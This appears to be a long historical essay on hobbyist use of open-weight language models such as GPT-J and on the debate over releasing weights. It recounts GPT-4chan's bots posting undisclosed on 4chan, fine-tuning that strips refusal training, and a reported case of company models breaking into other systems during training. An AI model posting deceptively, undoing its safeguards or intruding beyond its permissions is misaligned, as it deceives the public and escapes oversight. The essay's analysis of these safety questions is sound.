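An 8-bit number can have only 256 values, so rounding a model's numbers to 8 bits can spoil the results. If all the numbers in a row lie between −1 and 1, that range can be divided into steps of about 0.008, which is fine enough. But if the row also contains a 60, the steps have to grow to about 0.47, and everything between −1 and 1 rounds to one of five values. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that large models produce such outliers as they process text. Their method does the affected parts of the calculation in 16 bits and handles more than 99.9% of the values in 8. This halved the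 memory needed and caused no measurable loss of quality in models of up to 175 billion weights. By this arithmetic, GPT-NeoX-20B would need about 20 GB, which fits on one RTX 3090 instead of two.

FlexGen, released in February 2023, went much further and spread a model over the graphics card, main memory and a solid-state drive. According to *FlexGen* (2023), the paper that followed in March, it ran OPT-175B at one token per second on a computer with a single 16 GB card and 208 GB of main memory. That speed was the combined total for 144 texts processed at once. Each text got a new token about every two and a half minutes, so a 60-token reply would have taken nearly two and a half hours. This was useful for processing many documents overnight, but too slow for an interactive game.

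### Borrowed computers

Many players avoided the memory problem by using someone else's machine. By 16 May 2021, KoboldAI let people without an 8 GB card run GPT-Neo on Google Colab, the service Walton had first used to give away AI Dungeon. KoboldAI later added GPT-J and its fine-tuned versions, which ran on Google's TPUs. Someone with a cheap laptop could then use for free a model that otherwise required an RTX 3090.

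Running KoboldAI on Google's hardware was not very convenient. Skein took 15 minutes to load even after version 1.17 had halved the time. KoboldAI warned that after about half an hour Google might ask users to prove they were human, and that it could shut down a session without notice. The setup also wasn't local, since the model processed and continued every story on Google's hardware. The program saved stories to the player's Google Drive by default, though players could download them instead.

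Around September 2022, a developer known as dbzer0 launched the KoboldAI Horde, which generated text on volunteers' computers. dbzer0 was making a free video game that needed generated stories and could not afford to pay for every player's text. According to dbzer0's *The KoboldAI Horde*, a central server passed each request to a volunteer's PC running KoboldAI, which wrote the reply and sent it back. The choice of models depended on who was online, and the best one available might have anywhere from 2.7 billion to 20 billion weights.

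The Horde encrypted text in transit and did not store it, but the volunteer whose PC processed it could read it. dbzer0 told users this and advised against using the service for "the really steamy stuff" or for stories about real people. Volunteers would not know who had written a story, which gave some protection. Players who had left AI Dungeon because its staff might read their stories still risked having a stranger read them on the Horde.

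Half a year later the Horde merged with a busier sister service for images, according to dbzer0's *Merging of the Hordes. The AI Horde is live!*. By then it rationed access to its computers with points called kudos. Volunteers earned kudos for staying online and for generating text, with more for larger models, and users spent them on requests. Anyone could run up a negative balance, but when the service was busy, users with the most kudos went first. dbzer0 introduced the system when a 13-billion-weight model called Erebus was still "fresh", and KoboldAI's *OPT-13B-Erebus* (2022) dates that model's first upload to 9 September, so the system probably launched around then.

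### Fine-tuning for adventures, novels, erotica and chat

Base models could write stories but needed a lot of guidance, so KoboldAI's contributors fine-tuned them for particular kinds of writing and released the resulting models for free. The table shows some of the best-known ones.

| Model | Base model | Text used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Horni | GPT-Neo 2.7B | a large collection of stories from the erotica site Literotica |
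| Adventure 6B | GPT-J | text adventures much like those behind AI Dungeon |
| Skein | GPT-J | light novels (short Japanese novels) and interactive fiction |
| Janeway | GPT-J | about 2,210 ebooks, mostly science fiction and fantasy |
| Lit | GPT-J | 2 GB of light novels, erotica and annotated literature |
| Erebus | OPT 13B | six collections of adult stories |
| Pygmalion | GPT-J | 56 MB of dialogue |

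The choice of model affected play. Adventure wrote as if the story had a "you" in it and, outside the program's adventure mode, would write the player's actions for them. Janeway was suited to ordinary prose and handled typed commands badly.

Fine-tuning took far less time and text than the original training. KoboldAI's *Model Card for GPT-J-6B-Skein* reports about 14 hours of training at 5,265 tokens per second, or roughly 265 million tokens. GPT-J's original training took five weeks and used about 1,500 times as many tokens. Preparing the text may well have taken more work than the fine-tuning itself. Skein's makers removed passages duplicated when players walked through the same room twice, cut messages such as "thank you for playing", and used software to turn the clipped commands of old text adventures into fuller sentences.

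They also put a line listing the themes at the start of texts. Players could then steer the model towards those themes by typing a similar line into the author's note. Version 1.17 let model makers change the wording that KoboldAI put around the note, so players only had to enter a genre.

Very little evidence shows how good these models were. Skein's model card has "More information needed" in place of test results, and most of the praise for the other models comes from the people who made or distributed them.

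Horni, Lit and Erebus were trained on stories from Literotica, which EleutherAI had deliberately left out of the Pile. Gao and colleagues had planned to include the stories and had already downloaded and processed them, but gave three reasons for dropping them. First, they had decided against fan fiction because other text was easier to get, so Literotica would have been the only short fiction in the Pile and would probably have skewed the model. Second, it needed far more checking than they had given other sources. Third, it contained a lot of stereotyping, including racial fetishes, and they were "not comfortable" including it.

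Thompson (2021), in *EleutherAI*, quotes a contributor who had "argued heavily" for keeping the stories and said that the processed copy was still online. Horni's maker may have used that copy or collected the stories again. Either way, EleutherAI's decision affected only its own models' training data. According to KoboldAI's *OPT 13B*, Erebus's maker kept only Literotica stories that readers had rated at least 4.5 out of 5. This would reduce the stereotyping only if readers had given lower ratings to stories that contained it.

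Pygmalion-6B, from January 2023, was a model for chatting with invented characters. A group called PygmalionAI built it from a version of GPT-J that another hobbyist had adapted for conversation. PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion 6B* describes the new data as dialogue from several sources, some of it partly machine-written. Training covered about 48.5 million tokens, probably around three passes through the 56 MB of data, on four data-centre graphics cards.

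The user wrote a few sentences about the character's persona, then added some sample dialogue and a first message. The model continued the text as the character, much as GPT-J continued a story, except that the text looked like a script. PygmalionAI warned that the model was unsuitable for minors and would produce X-rated text in some circumstances. It also said under "Known issues" that it hadn't played with the model enough to list any.

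### Soft prompts

Every fine-tuned version of GPT-J was another 12 GB download, but a soft prompt could change the model's style with a file thousands of times smaller. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, Google, April 2021) introduced the technique, and KoboldAI supported it from version 1.17.

A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed in front of the text. Like the vectors that represent tokens, each is a list of 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, but they don't correspond to any words. Training gradually adjusts only these vectors, leaving the model's weights unchanged, so that the model better predicts a sample text. If the sample is transcripts of a television series, for example, the vectors make the model more likely to write scenes in that style.

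A 20-vector soft prompt for GPT-J contains 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. The model has 6.05 billion weights, about 74,000 times as many. The soft prompt takes up 164 kilobytes at half precision and uses 20 of the 2,048 positions in the context window. Players could switch soft prompts mid-story and make their own for free on Colab. KoboldAI recommended using more than a megabyte of text to make one. A soft prompt made for GPT-J worked with fine-tuned versions of GPT-J but not with GPT-Neo.

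Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts came close to full fine-tuning as models grew past a few billion weights. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient fine-tuning methods, reported that the two became comparable at around 10 billion weights, somewhat more than GPT-J had. Those results came from language-understanding tests with a different kind of model, so they are only a rough guide to how well soft prompts worked for fiction. KoboldAI told users that a soft prompt could not hold as much information as a fully trained model.

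Many soft prompts imitated existing books and shows. KoboldAI left these out of its downloads because of copyright ("We do not want to put the entire project at risk") and sent players to its Discord server and a community site for them. But it still offered Janeway in the program's menu, although many of the 2,210 ebooks used to train that model were presumably under copyright too.

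## What the period contributed to the debate over open weights

Hobbyists could train GPT-J on whatever they liked because EleutherAI had chosen to release the weights. The group defended that choice in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which was online by June 2021. Several of its arguments still come up when governments consider restricting open weights, though for most of them no source shows that later writers got them from EleutherAI.

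### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI was "quite certain" that publishing a large model would do more good than harm, mainly because it would help safety research. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and some abilities appear only in larger models. The group thought the first AI capable of transforming society might be little more than a scaled-up version of existing models, so people should study those models before they became dangerous. It considered publishing a large model safe because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed.

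On *Episode 3* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast, in about 2022, EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy called releasing model weights an "arbitrage opportunity". Training a large model is very expensive but experimenting on a finished one is cheap, so one group could pay for the training once for everybody. David Bau's laboratory, for example, used GPT-J to study how models store facts. But released weights spare spammers the expense of training too, and Meta later showed with OPT-175B that a developer could give academics the weights without giving them to everyone.

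EleutherAI also argued that keeping GPT-3 private had done little to prevent harm. It estimated that over 99% of the damage came when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, which showed that such a model could be built by making a known design much bigger. Companies in the United States, China and South Korea were already building similar models. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to do more than 99% of the harm, and saw no way to keep the technology from them.

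Both percentages are guesses. The group's record also counts against its claim that if "random volunteers on the internet" could build such a model, just about anyone could. The volunteers never built one, stopping at 20 billion weights even with hardware from Google and CoreWeave. Leahy said on the podcast that two years earlier, only a few dozen people, all at large corporations, had really known how to train such models. The argument works for governments and big companies. It is much weaker for people who could fine-tune a model but could never have trained one from scratch, including nearly everyone who used KoboldAI.

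The post's remaining argument was that troll farms were already cheap and that delaying language models would not fix the public's vulnerability to their propaganda. EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had dealt with faked photographs by banning Photoshop. It also suspected companies of "security theatre" when they sold access to a hosted model and called this a contribution to safety. However, a delay can give people time to prepare even if it solves nothing else, and a company that hosts a model can cut off a user. OpenAI's pressure on AI Dungeon showed that companies did have this power and that they could use it clumsily.

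According to the post, EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the post gave no rule for models between those sizes. In practice, the group's models stayed behind what others had already built, which it could hardly have avoided with borrowed hardware.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had previously run policy at OpenAI, responded to GPT-J in *Import AI 253* within days of its release. He saw the model as part of a "multi-polar AI world" in which more and more groups would choose their own release strategies. He hinted that he disagreed with some of EleutherAI's arguments, without saying which, but was glad that the group had published them. Google had provided computing power without really acknowledging it, and Clark wondered whether the company's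 policy was to let language models "proliferate on the open internet".

### Leahy and Biderman after 2021

Leahy had already faced the same decision as a student in 2019, after building a copy of GPT-2. Leahy decided not to publish it when AI safety researchers argued that publishing would set a bad precedent. In 2022, after helping to release GPT-J, Leahy left with Sid Black to found Conjecture, an AI safety company that kept its research private by default.

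The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced Leahy as having moved from open-source to closed-source work. Some critics called the move a jump between extremes with little explanation. Leahy denied having changed position and told the Open Source Initiative that EleutherAI had never believed in publishing everything. The group had kept some discoveries private, including an early form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

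The limit in the 2021 post supports Leahy's account, but he became more worried. In 2022 he said that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake but probably wasn't. By 2026 he was US director of the campaign group ControlAI and said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that governments should make creating superintelligence a crime, as with nuclear bombs. Such a ban would cover both hosted and open models, so it is not really a position on open weights.

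Stella Biderman, who became EleutherAI's executive director, was still defending openness in late 2023. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, she argued that closed models are not safe and that "their dangers are just hidden". She said that users could easily get around the safety filters on commercial models, and that companies regularly suspended researchers who tested them. As an example of the harm secrecy does, she cited Minerva, a mathematics model that Google announced in 2022 but did not let mathematicians use. When she told a workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing it, a dozen academics thanked her afterwards.

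Some of the benefits Biderman listed depend on more than open weights. She wrote that people could check whether their own writing was in EleutherAI's training data, which is possible only because the group published the data too. She also called openness "a liability" and asked for clearer copyright law. EleutherAI had reason to think so, because publishing the Pile had let everyone see that the dataset contained Books3, the collection of pirated books. Authors have much less to base a complaint on when a company keeps its training text secret.

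EleutherAI argued for open weights on behalf of researchers. Neither the 2021 post nor the Senate statement mentions games, fiction or the privacy of people who write with a model. AI Dungeon's players had a different complaint, and there is little sign that they influenced EleutherAI's argument, though they benefited from it.

### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model called GPT-4chan. Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three million threads from /pol/, a 4chan board full of racist and antisemitic posts. Hobbyists had used the same technique to make GPT-J write novels or erotica. But Kilcher also connected the model to bots, which posted more than 30,000 messages on the board over a few days without disclosing that they were bots. According to The Gradient (2022), about half went up within 24 hours,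 and the number of posts exposed them as bots.

Kilcher put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download, with a warning that "the model is quite vile" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). He also published code for running it on a server, but not the code for the bots.

The argument that followed concerned two separate acts, posting the messages and releasing the weights. In *Decision to Post*, a thread on the model's page, KCramer accepted building and testing such a model but objected to letting it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, replied that the free download was also a problem. Oakden-Rayner wanted people seeking access to models like this one to register, describe their project and sign an agreement, as medical researchers often must do to get sensitive data.

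Kilcher asked critics for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. Nobody in the thread produced one, though the model had been out only a few days. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's article, thought the demand was close to absurd and compared it to publishing a malware kit and calling it harmless because no attack had happened yet. Anyone could have made a similar model from GPT-J, but Kilcher's release saved them the work. Kurenkov accepted that the model might help researchers detect hate speech, but pointed out that Kilcher could have asked them to email for access, as he did for the records of the bots' conversations.

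Kilcher also defended the model as more truthful than GPT-3, citing its score on TruthfulQA. The test's multiple-choice questions involve popular misconceptions, so models that have absorbed them score worse than chance. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 and GPT-J but still below chance. Kurenkov argued that fine-tuning had made it forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. If so, training GPT-J on gibberish would have raised its score even more. Kilcher replied that the result showed a flaw in the test, which is a fair point but doesn't support his claim that the model was more truthful.

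Hugging Face's chief executive called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first kept the model available for download, disabling only the feature for trying it on the website. When users objected that the download mattered more, the company rushed out a "gating" feature it had been working on, which let it restrict who could download a model. It soon disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

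The dispute over a GPT-J fine-tune sped up the introduction of gating on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Meta later used gating there for Llama 2. This is one of the clearest cases of the period affecting later practice. The dispute also showed the limits of gating, since Hugging Face could restrict its own copy of the model but not copies elsewhere.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated an open letter condemning Kilcher's "deployment" of the model. By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, but not to have it post deceptively on a public forum. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected that a mass letter against one independent researcher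 "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". The letter did not mention GPT-J or EleutherAI, or ask anyone to stop publishing base models, so it is poor evidence that the AI field had turned against open weights.

### LLaMA and the tools that followed

Meta had required applications only for the largest OPT model. With LLaMA, announced on 24 February 2023, it required them for all four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, and again allowed only non-commercial research. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research laboratory, had signed the GPT-4chan letter eight months earlier, but no source shows that this led to LLaMA's stricter terms.

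LLaMA drew on some of EleutherAI's technical work. Its training text included Books3, taken from the Pile, and Meta's researchers credited GPT-Neo with inspiring their use of rotary position embedding. They trained even the smallest LLaMA on about a trillion tokens, roughly two and a half times as many as GPT-J was trained on. They reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most tests.

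On 3 March 2023 someone posted a torrent of LLaMA's weights on 4chan, giving hobbyists a much better model than GPT-J, though without a licence to use it. The leak became a standard example in arguments about open weights, and the reading list for Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* includes a report of it. Because 4chan's users are anonymous, it is hard to tie the leak to any of the earlier communities.

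The hobbyists of 2021 and 2022 supplied some of the first programs people used with LLaMA, though they did not invent everything that made it popular at home. Georgi Gerganov, who did not come from the text-game scene, published llama.cpp on 10 March 2023. It ran LLaMA on a laptop's main processor and could store the weights in 4 bits each, which reduced the smallest LLaMA to roughly 3.4 GB, compared with 12.1 GB for GPT-J at half precision. Gerganov had already used the underlying code to run GPT-J on a laptop in 2022. A developer called oobabooga had started another popular program, text-generation-webui, in December 2022 for models such as GPT-J and OPT, and added LLaMA later. Within weeks of the LLaMA leak, a KoboldAI contributor combined llama.cpp with KoboldAI's interface in a program now called KoboldCpp.

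AI Dungeon also adopted one of their models, Tiefighter. Latitude's *AI Models and Change Log* (2024) dates its experimental launch there to 20 February 2024. Latitude's *About our Basic AI Models* describes it as an open-source variant of Llama 2 13B, free for all players, without naming its maker. Henk717, one of KoboldAI's main contributors, had made it by merging several hobbyists' fine-tunes, and KoboldAI had published it on Hugging Face the previous autumn. KoboldAI had begun less than three years before the AI Dungeon launch, with a button for importing stories from AI Dungeon.

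### The US government's 2024 report

By 2023 the arguments had moved to much stronger models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues acknowledged that openness allows outside oversight, speeds up progress and spreads control over AI, but set these benefits against a growing potential for misuse. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on open weights. Longterm Wiki's *Open Source AI Safety* summarises its advice as monitoring open weights but not restricting them.

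The NTIA looked at marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond what people can already do with hosted models, search engines and other tools. Kilcher had demanded much the same comparison in the argument over GPT-4chan, but there is no sign that the agency got the idea from him. A likelier source is an early 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which the NTIA cited. Biderman co-wrote it, as did Percy Liang, who had organised the letter against Kilcher. EleutherAI therefore had a small but documented part in the US government's thinking. It is unclear whether anyone wrote to the NTIA on behalf of people who ran models at home.

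### Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI later returned to a weakness in its original case, which was that anyone can retrain a public model. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but according to Longterm Wiki, fine-tuning on as few as 200 examples can undo that training. The problem hardly arose with GPT-J, a base model with no such training to remove.

*Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 paper by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested whether filtering the training data could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including Biderman, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-J. They trained some on the full text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. To find that material, they used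 a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and a small classifier model to select which of those to drop.

The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. KoboldAI's contributors used around 265 million tokens to turn GPT-J into Skein, so an amount of text that could thoroughly change a model's style was not enough to restore the missing knowledge.

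The researchers also found that filtering doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't change models already in circulation. It probably works better for technical knowledge than for tone. EleutherAI had left Literotica's stories out of the Pile, but hobbyists fine-tuned models on them afterwards. Filtering GPT-J's training text would probably not have prevented GPT-4chan either.

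OpenAI had also filtered the training text of its open-weight models that month, but Biderman wanted the methods made public so others could improve on them. She told Fortune (2025) that companies' claims their data was too large to know had "pissed me off for a long time".

### The position in late 2026

The US government has so far mostly left open weights alone. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order giving the government access to certain models before release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its plan for testing such models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would leave out open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the voluntary tests would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open-weight models could face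 review later if they improved enough. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered, among other things.

In 2021, EleutherAI could argue that a larger model, GPT-3, was already in use and nothing terrible had happened. That argument is harder to make now. Xinhua reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (summer 2026) puts the best open models about six months behind the closed ones and reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

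The essay nevertheless opposes an immediate ban, partly because governments would act quickly after a first serious attack and partly because closed models show in advance what is coming. But nobody can recall the weights after that attack. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the same loss of control and argues that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right points. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, according to how safe their developers can show them to be. Leahy had also wanted to decide case by case, but the only threshold EleutherAI stated was size.

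Astral Codex Ten's argument for open weights is closer to the complaints of AI Dungeon's players than anything EleutherAI wrote in 2021 was. The essay argues that only open weights can make an AI "truly be the user's property" rather than something a company lets people use under its own rules. It doesn't mention AI Dungeon, and people could easily have reached the same view after other disputes with hosted services.

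The most powerful supporters of open weights are now companies. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred others signed a letter in favour of open weights. OpenAI, whose refusal to publish GPT-3 had prompted EleutherAI's founders to start the group, also signed. Anthropic did not sign and supported only open models without dangerous capabilities. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, naming lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Latitude had also lowered its costs when it moved AI Dungeon's free players to GPT-J.
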